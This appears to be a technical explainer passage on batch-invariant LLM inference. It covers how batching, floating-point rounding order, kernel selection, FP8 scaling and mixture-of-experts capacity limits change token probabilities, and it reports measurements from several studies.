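# How batch size and concurrent requests change a language model's token probabilities, and what batch-invariant inference requires

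## How a language model server groups requests and rounds numbers

Batch-invariant inference runs a large language model so that the output for one request is the same, down to the last bit, regardless of which other requests the computer is processing at the same time. Ordinary serving software does not guarantee this. It groups requests from many users into a batch and runs them through the model in one pass. The size of the batch can change the order in which the hardware adds long lists of numbers, and because computers round as they add, a different order can give a slightly different total. These small differences in intermediate results usually shift the probabilities of possible next words very little, but they occasionally change which word the model outputs.

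A model's probabilities can change without changing any word it chooses. The text can also change while a grader still marks the answer right, and individual answers can flip between right and wrong while average accuracy over a whole test hardly moves. Some uses still need the numbers to match bit for bit. *Detent* (Xin, Feng and colleagues, 2026) lists reproducible evaluation, verifiable inference (an outsider reruns the model to check what a provider served) and on-policy reinforcement learning, where a model trains on text it has just generated.

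### From prompt to token

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Gordic's *Inside vLLM* describes how vLLM, an open-source serving engine, handles a request, based on its code from August 2025. The engine splits the prompt into tokens, attaches settings such as the maximum answer length, and puts the request in a waiting queue. It then repeats a loop in which a scheduler selects requests for the next step, the GPU (the parallel processor that does the arithmetic) runs the model on them, and the engine appends each new token to its request. A request leaves the loop when the model produces an end-of-text token, or when the text reaches a length limit or a stop phrase.

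The engine processes each request in two phases, prefill and decode. In prefill, the model processes all the prompt's tokens in parallel. Its attention layers compute two vectors for every token, a key and a value, and use them to mix information from earlier tokens into later ones. The engine stores these vectors in a KV cache to avoid recomputing them. In each decode step, the model processes only the newest token, reads the earlier tokens' keys and values from the cache, and produces one more token. A 300-token answer therefore takes one prefill, which produces the first token, and 299 decode steps.

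Every step ends with a list of logits, one raw score $z_i$ for each token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns them into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

The logarithm of $p_i$ is the token's log probability, which researchers usually compare when they look for small numerical differences. Probabilities depend only on the differences between logits, so a token whose logit is 0.1 higher than another's is about 1.105 times as probable.

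The engine then picks a token. Under greedy decoding, also called temperature 0, it always takes the most probable one. Otherwise it samples by dividing the logits by a temperature, applying the softmax, and drawing a token at random according to the resulting probabilities. A seed is a starting number that makes the random draws repeatable.

A small change in the probabilities can change the text under both greedy decoding and sampling with a fixed seed. Greedy decoding picks a different token as soon as the top two change places. Sampling works as if the tokens' probabilities were laid end to end on a line from 0 to 1, and a random number picked the token whose stretch it lands in. If "yes" covers the stretch from 0 to 0.6002 and the random number is 0.6001, the model outputs "yes". If rounding shrinks that stretch to 0.6000, the same seed gives the next token on the line. Gond, Kamath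 and colleagues (2026) point out in *LLM-42* that numerical drift rarely changes which token is chosen, but that one changed token is enough to make the rest of the text diverge, because the model bases each later token on the text so far.

### Why servers batch, and who sets the batch size

Decoding for one user at a time wastes most of a GPU. To produce a single token, the processor must read all the model's weights from memory, and the reading takes far longer than the arithmetic. Ramani and Tantawi (2026), in *An Approximate Queueing Model of LLM Inference Serving for SLO-Driven Autoscaling*, explain the remedy. In one pass over a batch, the GPU loads each layer's weights once and applies them to every token in the batch. Their model of the time for a pass with $X$ active requests is a straight line:

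$$T(X) = \alpha + X\delta$$

Here $\alpha$ is the fixed time a pass takes, including loading the weights, and $\delta$ is the average time each request adds. If, for illustration, $\alpha$ is 10 milliseconds and $\delta$ is 0.1, a server decoding for one user produces about 99 tokens a second. With 50 users it produces about 3,300, and each user waits 15 milliseconds per token instead of 10.1. Gond and colleagues measured a server that generated 845 tokens a second with ten concurrent requests and 931 with eleven, so each request kept its speed of roughly 85 tokens a second.

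Early batching schemes ran a group of requests until the last one had finished. The serving system Orca replaced this with continuous batching, in which finished requests leave the batch and waiting ones can join between any two steps of the model. *Beyond Binary Priorities* (2026) describes continuous batching as the standard in all modern serving systems. The engines vLLM, Ollama and SGLang use it by default, according to *Adaptive Request Scheduling for CodeLLM Serving with SLA Guarantees* (2025), and a setting caps the number of requests active at once.

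Below that cap, the batch size depends on other users' traffic. A request that needs 299 decode steps may share the first step with three other requests and the last with a hundred. The number of tokens in a pass varies even more than the number of requests, because vLLM's scheduler first takes the requests that are already decoding and then fills the rest of its token budget with prefill work. One user's long document can therefore add hundreds of tokens to a pass in which every other request adds one token. If an operator runs several copies of the engine, traffic also affects which copy a request goes to. According to Gordic, vLLM's load balancer scores each copy at four times its waiting requests plus its running requests, and picks the copy with the lowest score.

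This traffic is also irregular. Ramani and Tantawi cite a 213-day trace of Microsoft's Azure OpenAI services in which the variability of arrivals changed sharply from one 20-minute window to the next. The batch size on the GPU does not follow every change exactly, because engines often prepare the GPU's work in advance for a fixed set of batch sizes and pad each batch up to the next size in the set. *CORUN* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a 31-token step that runs at size 32 with one dummy token.

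None of this mixes the users' texts. The engine joins the sequences in a batch into one long sequence, but position numbers and masks restrict each token's attention to its own request. With exact arithmetic, the other requests would make no difference at all. ("Batch prompting", the subject of *Batch Prompting* (2023), is a different matter: it puts several questions into one prompt, which the model then reads as a single text.)

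### Floating-point numbers and the order of a sum

Computers store most of a model's numbers in floating point, a binary form of scientific notation. NVIDIA's white paper *Floating Point and IEEE 754 Compliance for NVIDIA GPUs* describes the three fields of a floating-point number: a sign, an exponent that gives the power of two, and a fraction that gives the digits. For example, −192 is −1.5 × 2<sup>7</sup>. The fraction has a fixed number of bits, so a format can represent only certain values, and the hardware normally rounds any other result to the nearest one. Three formats matter most for language models.

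| Format | Exponent bits | Fraction bits | Gap between neighbouring values from 1 to 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FP32 | 8 | 23 | 0.00000012 |
| FP16 | 5 | 10 | 0.00098 |
| BF16 | 8 | 7 | 0.0078 |

FP16 and BF16 take half the memory of FP32. BF16 covers about the same range of magnitudes as FP32, but with larger gaps between the numbers it can represent. In *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) illustrate the loss of precision with the number 1.00012, which FP32 stores as roughly 1.00012004 and both 16-bit formats store as 1.0.

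The gap between neighbouring BF16 values doubles at every power of two. It is 0.00003 near 0.004 and 0.125 between 16 and 32. If an engine holds its logits in BF16 and the largest are about 20, those logits can differ only by multiples of 0.125, and a single step of that size changes the ratio of two tokens' probabilities by 13 per cent.

Because of rounding, the way a sum is grouped can change its result. In exact arithmetic, $(a+b)+c$ always equals $a+(b+c)$, a property called associativity, but floating-point addition is not associative. Yuan and colleagues give a BF16 example with the numbers 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1.0, whose true sum is 1.0043. The next BF16 value above 1.0 is 1.0078, and the midpoint between the two is about 1.0039. A result between these two values rounds down to 1.0 if it is below the midpoint and up to 1.0078 if it is above.

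- **Small numbers first.** 0.0016 + 0.0027 gives 0.0043, which BF16 can hold almost exactly. Adding 1.0 gives 1.0043. That lies above the midpoint, so the result is 1.0078.
- **1.0 earlier.** 0.0016 + 1.0 gives 1.0016, which lies below the midpoint and rounds to 1.0. Adding 0.0027 gives 1.0027, which also rounds to 1.0. Both small numbers have vanished.

The two results differ in their last bit only, and neither is right.

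With FP32, the same three numbers give the same bits in both orders. Higher precision makes order-dependent differences smaller but doesn't rule them out. Yuan and colleagues' other example, the sum of 0.1, −0.1 and 0.2, still depends on the order in FP32. NVIDIA's white paper gives another example, in which two ways of grouping three FP32 numbers very close to 2, 1 and 8 produce sums about a millionth apart. Each addition in these examples follows the international standard for floating-point arithmetic, so the differences are not hardware errors. NVIDIA notes that any CPU or GPU that supports the format would return the same two answers.

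Rounding can give a longer sum more possible totals, depending on the order in which the numbers are added. In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), Horace He of the AI company Thinking Machines Lab added four positive numbers and their negatives, whose exact sum is zero, in 10,000 random orders and got 102 different totals.

A language model's computation consists largely of long sums, called reductions. Each entry in the product of two matrices is a sum of many small products, and attention and normalization also add up long lists. A kernel is a program that carries out one operation on the GPU. To add four products, a kernel might compute $((p_1+p_2)+p_3)+p_4$, one addition after another, or $(p_1+p_2)+(p_3+p_4)$, where two cores can each add a pair at the same time. The order of these additions is the kernel's reduction order. Many kernels choose it based on the batch size,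 because that determines how much other work there is to keep the cores busy.

### Three properties: determinism, position invariance, batch invariance

People often call a model "nondeterministic" when its answer changes from one try to the next. The word covers several failures, which need different remedies.

Run-to-run determinism, the weakest of the relevant guarantees, means that running the same whole batch again on the same system gives the same bits. *Controlling Floating-Point Determinism in NVIDIA CCCL* (NVIDIA, 2026) defines it for a kernel as identical outputs from the same input, launch configuration and GPU. A kernel can lack even this guarantee if its cores add to a shared total in whatever order they finish. The kernels in a language model's forward pass generally avoid doing this. When Thinking Machines multiplied the same two BF16 matrices a thousand times on a GPU, every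 result matched the first bit for bit.

The other two properties concern one request inside a batch. Zhao and colleagues define both in symbols. They treat a batch of $n$ requests as a list $X$, with $x_i$ for the request in place $i$, and write $F_n$ for the kernel at that batch size and $F_n(X)_i$ for its output in place $i$. The kernel is batch-invariant if

$$x_i = x'_j \;\Rightarrow\; F_n(X)_i = F_m(X')_j \quad \text{for all } n, m, i, j.$$

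A request at position $i$ in a batch of any size $n$ must produce the same output at position $j$ in a batch of any size $m$, whatever else the batches contain.

Position invariance asks for less. It holds the batch's shape fixed and only moves requests around within it. For every permutation matrix $P$, which reorders the batch,

$$F_n(PX) = P\,F_n(X).$$

Shuffling the requests and then running the kernel must give the same result as running the kernel and then shuffling the outputs. A batch-invariant kernel always meets this requirement, since a shuffled batch is just another batch. A kernel can also meet it without being batch-invariant, for example by using one reduction order for every row in a batch of 8 and another for every row in a batch of 64. Gond and colleagues observe that run-to-run determinism is weaker still. A deterministic kernel could add the values in row 1 in a different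 order from those in row 5, as long as it repeated both orders on every run.

The formula for position invariance restricts what happens when requests trade places, but not what happens when one is replaced by a request with different content. An operation that rescales every row by the average of the whole batch would satisfy the formula, at least in exact arithmetic, and would still let one user's text affect another's result. Zhao and colleagues rule this out with a separate condition that each request's computation is isolated from the values of the others. In the models they study, the attention masks and separate caches provide this isolation.

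To define batch invariance for a whole serving engine, Xin and colleagues write a request's output as $F(x, s; M, D, T; B)$, where $x$ is the prompt and $s$ is the sampling seed. $M$ is the model's code and weights, $D$ is the deployment (the engine, the type of GPU and the number of GPUs sharing the model), and $T$ is the settings that the operator fixes before serving begins. $B$ is the batch state, which covers everything that varies from moment to moment: the other requests, the request's row in the batch, and how much of its prompt is already cached. The engine is batch-invariant if changing $B$ alone never changes the output. A batch-invariant engine may still produce different bits after a change of GPU or software version, because those belong to $D$.

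### A deterministic server with unpredictable answers

These distinctions explain how the forward pass of a server such as vLLM can be deterministic while its users get varying answers at temperature 0, an apparent contradiction that He describes in the Thinking Machines post.

Suppose a user sends a prompt on Monday, when the server is idle, and again on Tuesday, when it is processing forty other requests. The two batches have different sizes, so the kernels add numbers in different orders and the answers may differ. Replaying all of Tuesday's requests in the same batches would reproduce Tuesday's answer exactly, because the server gives the same outputs when the complete set of requests and their batching are the same. The user controls only one of those requests and can't observe the others, so from the user's perspective the server's load acts as a hidden random variable.

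Setting a seed does not remove the effect of server load, because load changes the token probabilities and the seed fixes only the random draws used to sample from them. Seeded sampling also needs care because a request can move to a different slot in the batch when others finish. Zhao and colleagues attach the random number generator to the request rather than to the slot, so the request receives the same random number at each step even if it changes slots.

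vLLM's own documentation draws the practical line between a server whose operator controls all the traffic and one that is open to the public. By default the engine does not guarantee reproducible results, "for the sake of performance", as vLLM's *Reproducibility* page puts it. In offline use, where one program submits all the prompts, a setting can make the scheduling itself deterministic, and the same batches then form on every run. In online use the only option is to turn on batch invariance. An older version of vLLM's *Reproducibility* page offered online users nothing, on the ground that deterministic scheduling was "almost impossible" there. Both versions limit the promise to the same hardware and the same release of vLLM.

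## What the code and the arithmetic show: how batch size changes a result

### The thread-order explanation

Answers can vary at temperature 0 because tiny differences in log probabilities occasionally change which token ranks first. A contributor to *A question on determinism*, a thread on OpenAI's community forum, gave a common explanation for these differences, "inherent non determinism in GPU calculations". The argument for that explanation is based on timing. A GPU runs thousands of threads at once, and they don't finish in the same order every time. If each thread adds its share to a common total as soon as it is ready, the order of the additions changes from run to run, and so does the rounding.

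GPUs do have an instruction that works this way, the atomic add. If 100 cores each load one number and atomically add it to the same total, the hardware guarantees that all 100 numbers are added, but not in what order. According to *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (Cankaya, 2026), the order depends on factors such as which threads are waiting for memory, what the cache holds and whether heat has slowed the chip.

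Thinking Machines replied in September 2025 that this mechanism hardly ever operates when a language model generates text, because a typical forward pass contains no atomic adds. To avoid them when there are 500 rows to sum, kernel programmers can give each core whole rows, so that no two cores share a total. With only one row of 100 numbers, they can have five cores sum 20 numbers each and then add the five subtotals in a fixed order, which adds almost no overhead. *God Does Not Play Dice* (Bao, Wang and Chen, 2026) also describes unordered atomics as uncommon in modern forward passes. For training, however, Cankaya points to atomic adds in some code paths of the backward pass of FlashAttention-3, a widely used attention kernel.

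Two short tests support the reply. In the first, the repeated multiplication mentioned earlier, a thousand products of the same two 2,048 × 2,048 matrices agreed bit for bit. The GPU was using floating point and running many threads at once, so if the order in which threads finished determined the result, some of the products should have differed.

The second test changed only the batch size. It multiplied a matrix of 2,048 rows, representing a batch, by a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, and then multiplied the first row alone by the same matrix. Mathematically, the first row of the result is the same in both cases, but on the GPU the two versions of that row differed by up to 1,669.25. Rerunning the script gives the same gap, although another GPU or PyTorch version may give a different one.

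That number is large because of the test's inputs. The entries of both matrices run evenly from −1,000 to 1,000, so each entry of the first output row is a sum of 4,096 products that nearly cancel. When the products are added from first to last, the running sum climbs to about a billion and then falls back to a final value between roughly −330,000 and 1.7 million. Near a billion, neighbouring FP32 values are 64 apart, and a few dozen roundings of that size account for the gap. The test proves that the batch can change a row's result, but it does not indicate how far a real model's logits would move.

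In 2026 Cankaya found an exception to the claim about atomics. Operators often store a model's weights as 4-bit or 8-bit integers to save memory, and a dequantization kernel converts them back during computation. Some of these kernels use atomic adds. Cankaya ran Qwen 3 8B with weights in the integer format GPTQ, and repeated runs agreed exactly when vLLM's "marlin" kernel was switched on. When it was switched off, vLLM used the "exllama" kernel instead, whose source code calls the atomic add, and the log probabilities changed from run to run. Kimi-K2-Thinking, a large model with 4-bit weights, also varied between identical runs, and Cankaya traced this to its dequantization too. The tests covered Mistral, Qwen, Kimi, DeepSeek and GLM models in several number formats, and all the other results repeated bit for bit once hardware, software and batch were fixed.

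The old explanation is therefore correct for the affected kernels, and recording or fixing the batch size would not make their results repeatable. In the other kernels, the software and the input shape, which includes the batch size, determine the order of additions in advance.

### Four numbers, two batch sizes

Zhao and colleagues illustrate the effect of shape with a kernel that sums the four numbers $a, b, c, d$ in each row of its input, on a GPU reduced to two cores. If the batch has one row, giving the row to one core would leave the other idle. The kernel therefore splits the row. One core computes $a+b$, the other computes $c+d$, and the kernel adds the two subtotals:

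$$(a+b)+(c+d)$$

If the batch has four rows, there is enough work to give each core whole rows. Splitting them would only add an extra step, so one core adds the numbers of a row in sequence:

$$((a+b)+c)+d$$

Suppose $a = 1$ and $b = c = d = 0.003$, with every result rounded to BF16. In the large batch, each 0.003 is added to 1 separately and lost to rounding, as in the earlier three-number example, so the total is 1. In the small batch, the second core first adds two of them together, and 1 + 0.006 rounds up to 1.0078. Repeating the calculation at the same batch size gives the same total.

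Actual matrix kernels usually keep the running total in FP32 and convert it to BF16 only when they store it, as in the kernels that Cankaya reproduced in software. Most order-dependent differences then disappear in the conversion, because one BF16 gap spans 65,536 FP32 steps. Two totals that are eight FP32 steps apart become different BF16 numbers only about once in 8,192 cases. But a forward pass stores many values. If a model had 32 layers and stored just 4,096 values in each, about 16 of the 131,072 values would differ at that rate, and every later layer would compute with the altered values.

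### Where the batch size enters

The kernels in a serving engine also adapt to the batch in other ways, mostly to keep the cores busy rather than for accuracy.

A library can compute a matrix multiplication in several ways. The usual method cuts the output matrix into rectangular tiles and assigns each tile to one core, which computes every sum in that tile from start to finish. The output has one row for each token in the pass, so the number of rows is the number of active requests in decode and the total number of prompt tokens in prefill. Thinking Machines calculates that a 1,024 × 1,024 output cut into 128 × 128 tiles gives only 64 tiles, which is too few to occupy all 132 cores of an H100 GPU. To occupy more cores, the library can use smaller tiles, which may group the additions differently. It can also use split-K, in which two or more cores each compute part of the same sum and then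 combine their parts, as in the four-number example.

A variant called stream-K divides the sums differently for different tiles to even out the work. A request's result can then depend on its row in the batch as well as the batch's size.

The batch size can also change the instruction that does the multiplying. Tensor cores are circuits that multiply small blocks of numbers and add up the products in an order fixed in the chip. Cankaya notes that on an A100 GPU, each step adds eight BF16 products to the running total, and one instruction chains two such steps. The circuit shifts all the products to match the largest one, cuts off the bits that no longer fit, and adds what is left, without rounding after each addition. The result therefore depends on which products fall into the same step. An instruction built for 256 rows wastes most of its work on a batch of 32, so libraries switch to a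 smaller instruction. For a single row, the fastest kernels often avoid tensor cores.

NVIDIA's cuBLAS library, whose source code is not public, makes these choices for most matrix multiplications. Cankaya listed the kernel cuBLAS selected for each matrix shape and found no obvious pattern. Adjacent batch sizes only sometimes get the same kernel and the same bits. Cankaya also quotes the statement in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report on a family of Chinese open-weight models, that cuBLAS "cannot achieve batch invariance".

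In attention, the long sum runs over the earlier tokens of the request. During decode each request has only one new token, so a small batch with long texts would leave most cores idle. Split-KV solves this by dividing the stored keys and values among several cores and merging the partial results. Bao and colleagues print a kernel that shows the dependence plainly. It comes from their study of kernels written by AI agents, in which 19 of the 83 kernels that process a batch gave an unchanged input different results in different batches. For a batch of $B$ requests with long texts, the kernel sets the number of splits to

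$$s = \min\left(64, \left\lceil \frac{528}{8B} \right\rceil\right)$$

where the brackets mean rounding up. The cache is stored in pages, blocks that hold a fixed number of tokens. If every request has 100 pages, the formula gives the following.

| Requests in the batch | Splits per request | Pages in each split |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64 | 1 or 2 |
| 4 | 17 | 5 or 6 |
| 16 | 5 | 20 |
| 66 or more | 1 | 100 |

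The user's text is the same in all four cases, but the sums computed from it are grouped differently each time. FlashAttention-3 behaves similarly. Xin and colleagues read its selection code and found that the number of splits and the tile width both depend on the batch.

Batch size also affects kernel settings in mixture-of-experts models, which have many sub-networks, called experts, and send each token to a few of them. The kernel that runs the experts reads its settings from a table prepared in advance, using the row nearest to the number of tokens in the batch. If the table had rows for 16 and 32 tokens, a batch of 23 tokens would use the 16-token row and a batch of 25 would use the 32-token row. SGLang's tuning procedure tries 1,920 configurations for each of 18 token counts.

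When several GPUs share a model, an all-reduce adds up their partial results after many of the layers. The engine picks the all-reduce algorithm by the number of bytes to be sent, which grows with the number of tokens. With four GPUs, this is the earlier four-number sum with one number from each GPU, and a different algorithm may add them in a different order. In a ring all-reduce, the order also depends on a number's position in the data being sent, so moving a request to another row can change its result.

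Changing a kernel's configuration does not always change its output. Xin and colleagues compared two tile widths of FlashAttention-3 on a model with small attention heads, and 31 of 32 log probabilities differed. They also compared the 18 tuned expert configurations for Qwen3-30B-A3B with the single one that SGLang uses in its deterministic mode, and the results were all identical. Someone reading the source code can find where a batch can alter the arithmetic, but has to run the kernels to learn whether it does.

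Zhao and colleagues classified the kernels in their own serving stack by the two properties defined earlier, batch invariance and position invariance.

| Operation | Same bits at any batch size | Same bits in any row of a fixed-size batch |
|---|---|---|
| Mean, RMSNorm (a rescaling step), softmax | No | Yes |
| Matrix multiplication | No | Yes |
| Attention with split-KV | No | No |
| Attention without split-KV | Yes | Yes |
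| Ring all-reduce | No | No |
| All-reduce with a fixed tree | Yes | Yes |

The table describes particular implementations, and others can behave differently. For example, matrix multiplication with stream-K would fail in both columns. The entry for attention without split-KV is also less certain, because the lengths of the other requests can still affect the kernel.

### The lengths of the other requests

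Two batches with the same number of requests can differ greatly in the lengths of their cached texts. The attention kernel that Bao and colleagues print sets the number of splits partly by the average of those lengths. Four requests with 20 pages each get nine splits apiece. If one of the four has 100 pages instead, the average rises from 20 to 40 pages, the kernel switches to a higher target, and all four requests get 17 splits each, including the three whose texts have not changed.

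*Vosti* (Qin, Du and colleagues, 2026) reports a subtler case in FlashAttention-3. Some models, such as Google's Gemma 3, have layers in which a token attends only to a window of recent tokens. The kernel has to mask out older tokens, but it can skip this step if no text in the batch is long enough to need it. The choice depends on a single upper bound on length for the whole batch, and it also changes the kernel's tiles. One long request can therefore cause a short request in the same batch to run through a different version of the kernel.

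Their measurements suggest that this matters in practice. They ran the same prompts alone and in batches of two, four and eight, and compared the complete lists of logits bit for bit. On Llama-3.1-8B, which has no such windows, 177 of 296 comparisons matched in vLLM with its default settings and 156 in SGLang. All 296 matched in both engines' deterministic modes, running FlashAttention-3. On Gemma3-4B, the default settings gave 70 matches in vLLM and 81 in SGLang, and the deterministic modes raised these to only 193 and 206. Qin and colleagues attribute some, but not all, of the remaining mismatches to the length bound. They add that such a mismatch isn't necessarily a bug, since it may not matter for the intended use.

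### When the content of other requests matters

The effects described so far depend on how many tokens the other requests contain, not on which tokens they are. If another request's prompt changed from a poem to a recipe of the same length, the kernels would receive the same shapes and add in the same order. In Cankaya's experiments, the identity of the other requests' tokens never had any effect. Two techniques can make token identity matter, for reasons unrelated to the order of additions.

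Dynamic per-tensor scaling, a way of using the 8-bit number format FP8, can make one request's result depend on the data in other requests. FP8 has so few values that an engine must first rescale the data to fit. The most common variant goes up to 448 and keeps three fraction bits. The engine finds the largest number in the whole block of data, divides everything by a scale that brings that number to 448, and rounds. The block contains the rows of every request in the batch, so a large number in one request can change the scale for all of them.

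Suppose the largest number in a batch is 44.8, which makes the scale 0.1. A value of 3.3 in one request is then stored as 33 before rounding. Between 32 and 64 this format can represent only multiples of 4, so 33 rounds to 32 and the engine computes with 3.2. If another request joins the batch and its largest number is 67.2, the scale becomes 0.15 and the same 3.3 becomes 22, which the format can represent exactly. The second request has changed the first request's value by 3 per cent. That is far larger than a difference in the last bit of an FP32 sum, and fixing the order of additions would not remove it. Xin and colleagues list these scales among the limits of their system and say that batch-invariant FP8 serving needs a separate scale for each token, or scales set in advance.

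The other technique is a capacity limit on experts. A mixture-of-experts model runs fastest when its experts receive equal numbers of tokens, which they rarely do. Many designs therefore set a maximum for each expert. Hayes, Shumailov and Yona (2024), in *Buffer Overflow in Mixture of Experts*, give the usual formula:

$$B_e = \text{round}\left(\frac{k\,C\,N}{n}\right)$$

$N$ is the number of tokens in the batch, $k$ the number of experts each token uses, and $n$ the number of experts. If tokens were spread evenly, each expert would receive $kN/n$ of them, and the capacity factor $C$ sets how much room each expert has beyond that. Once an expert is full, further tokens either go to another expert or are dropped. A dropped token skips the full expert, and its data passes to the next layer without that expert's contribution.

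Because of this limit, one request can use up expert capacity that another needs. Hayes and colleagues describe two requests of two tokens each and an expert that can take only two tokens. If the router ranks that expert first for all four tokens and the engine assigns them in order, the first request's tokens fill the expert and it processes none of the second's. If the router had ranked a different expert first for the first request's tokens, the second request's tokens would have fit.

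Sherman Chann proposed this as the reason GPT-4's answers varied at temperature 0 in the 2023 blog post *Non-determinism in GPT-4 is caused by Sparse MoE*. It remained a hypothesis because OpenAI had not published the model's design. Ordinary rounding could also explain the variation, since the outputs of models without experts, such as Llama-3.1-8B, also change with the batch. The variation in GPT-4's answers was therefore not good evidence that it dropped tokens.

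Hayes and colleagues then showed that the mechanism can work in a toy setting. They added a capacity limit to the open model Mixtral-8x7B, which normally has none, and found that other inputs in the batch could change its most probable answer to a simple sum. Their attempts failed when the capacity factor was 2 or more, and also on the unmodified model.

Many designers have since moved to dropless routing, in which every expert processes all the tokens sent to it, however uneven the load. *Slicing and Dicing* (2026), a study of how to configure mixtures of experts, argues against capacity limits because the common capacity factor of 2 leaves at least half of the capacity unused, and a sufficiently uneven batch still overflows. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a model trained without a capacity limit. Early training steps took about 15 per cent longer than with a capacity factor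 of 1.5, but the difference shrank as the router learned to balance the load.

Token dropping is still in use. *TuringLLM* (2026), a report from the carmaker Xpeng on a model with 20 billion parameters, describes dropless routing in pretraining but a capacity factor of 1.25 when the deployed model processes prompts. With 256 experts and about eight per token, a prompt of 4,000 tokens would send an average of 125 tokens to each expert, and the limit would be about 156. If more arrive, the expert keeps those with the highest router scores. An additional expert processes every token, which reduces the effect of dropping. During reinforcement learning, each device handles one prompt at a time, so tokens compete only with others from the same prompt. The same would be true in deployment if a server processed prompts one by one. If it applied the limit to several users' prompts together, their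 tokens would compete with each other.

Some research models drop tokens by design. In expert-choice routing, experts select tokens rather than the reverse, so some tokens may not get an expert. *Expert-Choice Routing Enables Adaptive Computation in Diffusion Language Models (2026)* reports that a version with varying capacity left an average of 8 per cent of tokens per layer without a routed expert, and that the first layer of both versions tested left out between 20 and 32 per cent. Shared experts still processed all of these tokens.

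Some current models use capacity limits and others don't. Anyone can check an open model's routing code to see whether it drops tokens. If the developer of a closed model hasn't described its routing, users can't tell from varying answers alone whether it does.

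## Experiments that change only the batch: effects on probabilities and tokens

To measure how far other requests move a model's probabilities, researchers hold one request fixed, change the requests around it, and compare the outputs.

### Log probabilities with changing neighbours

Cankaya ran such tests on unmodified copies of vLLM and of Hugging Face Transformers, a widely used model library. The tested request was always first in the batch. Its input, typically 10,000 tokens long, stayed the same while the number of other requests in the batch varied. Cankaya computed the distance between the log probabilities of two runs, which is zero only if they agree exactly. In decode, a single changed token would make the two runs continue different texts, so Cankaya fed the model the same prescribed tokens in every run, a technique called teacher forcing.

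The same batch gave identical results on two physical cards of the same GPU model. Adding neighbours generally changed the first request's log probabilities.

In decode, however, groups of adjacent batch sizes sometimes gave the same outputs. For example, the first request got the same log probabilities in a batch of 4 as in a batch of 5. The groups were the same for every prompt of a given length, which fits the earlier finding that shapes affect the results but which tokens the neighbouring requests contain does not. The groups became rarer as texts grew longer. Cankaya attributes this to attention having to sum over a longer KV cache, which can change the choice of kernel and tiles again.

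Prefill showed the opposite trend. The differences between batch sizes disappeared as prompts lengthened, first at the larger batch sizes, and none remained above about 4,000 tokens. A long prompt can occupy the GPU by itself, so there is then little benefit in the library switching kernels when other requests join the batch.

The 4,000-token threshold is specific to Cankaya's models, GPUs and software. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026), in *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, found a similar pattern at much shorter lengths with Qwen2.5-0.5B on an NVIDIA L4 GPU. They ran sequences alone and then in batches, and counted the positions where the difference between the two highest logits changed.

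| Batch size | 256 tokens each | 288 tokens each | 320 tokens each | 384 tokens each | 512 tokens each |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 53.8% | 56.2% | 54.1% | 53.5% | 0% |
| 16 | 54.8% | 55.9% | 54.3% | 54.3% | 0% |
| 32 | 54.8% | 55.2% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The zeros probably occur because at some shapes the library happens to add in the same order for the batch as for the sequence alone. The total number of tokens does not explain them, since more than half of the positions changed in a batch of 32 sequences of 288 tokens (9,216 in total), but none changed in a batch of 8 sequences of 512 tokens (4,096 in total). An operator who tested only at 512 tokens would wrongly conclude that this setup is batch-invariant. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty call the unchanged results accidental and warn against relying on them. They also found that the same kind of operation gave identical bits on an Apple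 GPU at shapes where the NVIDIA library did not.

Cankaya roughly ranks server changes by the size of their effect. The number format matters most, followed by the attention implementation and the GPU model. Batch size comes last, together with the number of GPUs sharing the model and the difference between prefill and decode.

Wu and Xu (2026), in *Behavioral Consistency in Machine Learning*, found a different order. They gave Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct 500 questions and recorded all 152,064 logits for the first token of each answer, changing one factor at a time. The middle column below shows the largest change in any logit for each question, averaged over all the questions.

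| Change | Largest logit shift, on average | Questions with a new top token |
|---|---|---|
| FP32 to FP16 | 0.033 | 3 of 500 |
| FP32 to BF16 | 0.257 | 9 of 500 |
| Batch of 1 to batch of 50, both in BF16 | 0.278 | 5 of 500 |
| BF16 weights to FP8 weights | 0.991 | 18 of 500 |
| Basic to fused attention, both in BF16 | 2.08 | 40 of 500 |

(Basic attention rounds its intermediate matrix to BF16, while fused attention keeps those values in FP32.)

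Here, changing the batch shifted the logits about as much as switching from FP32 to BF16. Prompt length may explain much of the disagreement. Most of Cankaya's prompts were long enough that the batch no longer affected prefill, while Wu and Xu's had a median length of 40 tokens. Batch size therefore has no fixed place in such a ranking.

In Wu and Xu's measurements, batching did not make the model's BF16 logits less accurate on average. The largest logit shift from the FP32 reference averaged 0.264 both for prompts run alone and for prompts run in batches of 50, although the two sets of BF16 results differed from each other.

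Xin and colleagues built a stricter test, which checks only whether any bit changes. Each of its 26 cells runs a request through an engine at temperature 0 in a reference batch, runs it a second time, and compares the bits of the first 16 log probabilities. For the second run, fourteen cells change the other requests in the batch, four change the row that the tested request occupies, and six change the share of the prompt that is already in the engine's cache. The remaining two repeat the reference batch unchanged. The researchers ran the cells on four H100 GPUs with each engine's standard settings.

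| Engine | Llama-3.1-70B | Qwen3-30B-A3B |
|---|---|---|
| SGLang | 9 of 26 cells changed | 5 of 26 cells changed |
| vLLM | 19 of 24 cells changed | 2 of 23 cells changed |

vLLM has fewer cells because the test prompt was too short to get a cache hit in some of them. Its two failures on Qwen3-30B-A3B might look close to invariance, but the result depends on which batches a tester tries. In nine harder cells, with 1 to 32 short, long or mixed neighbours, the standard engines failed between four and seven. Both engines' deterministic modes passed every cell. A failed cell may mean only that one log probability differs in its last bit, so these counts don't indicate how often the text changes.

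### When a shift changes the chosen token

Greedy decoding outputs a different token only if the order of the top logits changes. Suppose a request runs alone, and its two highest logits are $z_a$ for token $a$ and $z_b$ for token $b$. The gap between them is

$$g = z_a - z_b > 0.$$

In a larger batch the two logits shift by small amounts $\varepsilon_a$ and $\varepsilon_b$, and the new gap is

$$g' = g + (\varepsilon_a - \varepsilon_b).$$

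Token $b$ overtakes token $a$ when $g'$ is negative, which means

$$\varepsilon_b - \varepsilon_a > g.$$

Raising both logits equally doesn't change which token ranks higher. The order reverses only if the lower logit gains more than the gap on the higher one. If it gains exactly the gap, the two tokens tie. According to Gond and colleagues, SGLang's sampler then picks the one that comes first in the vocabulary.

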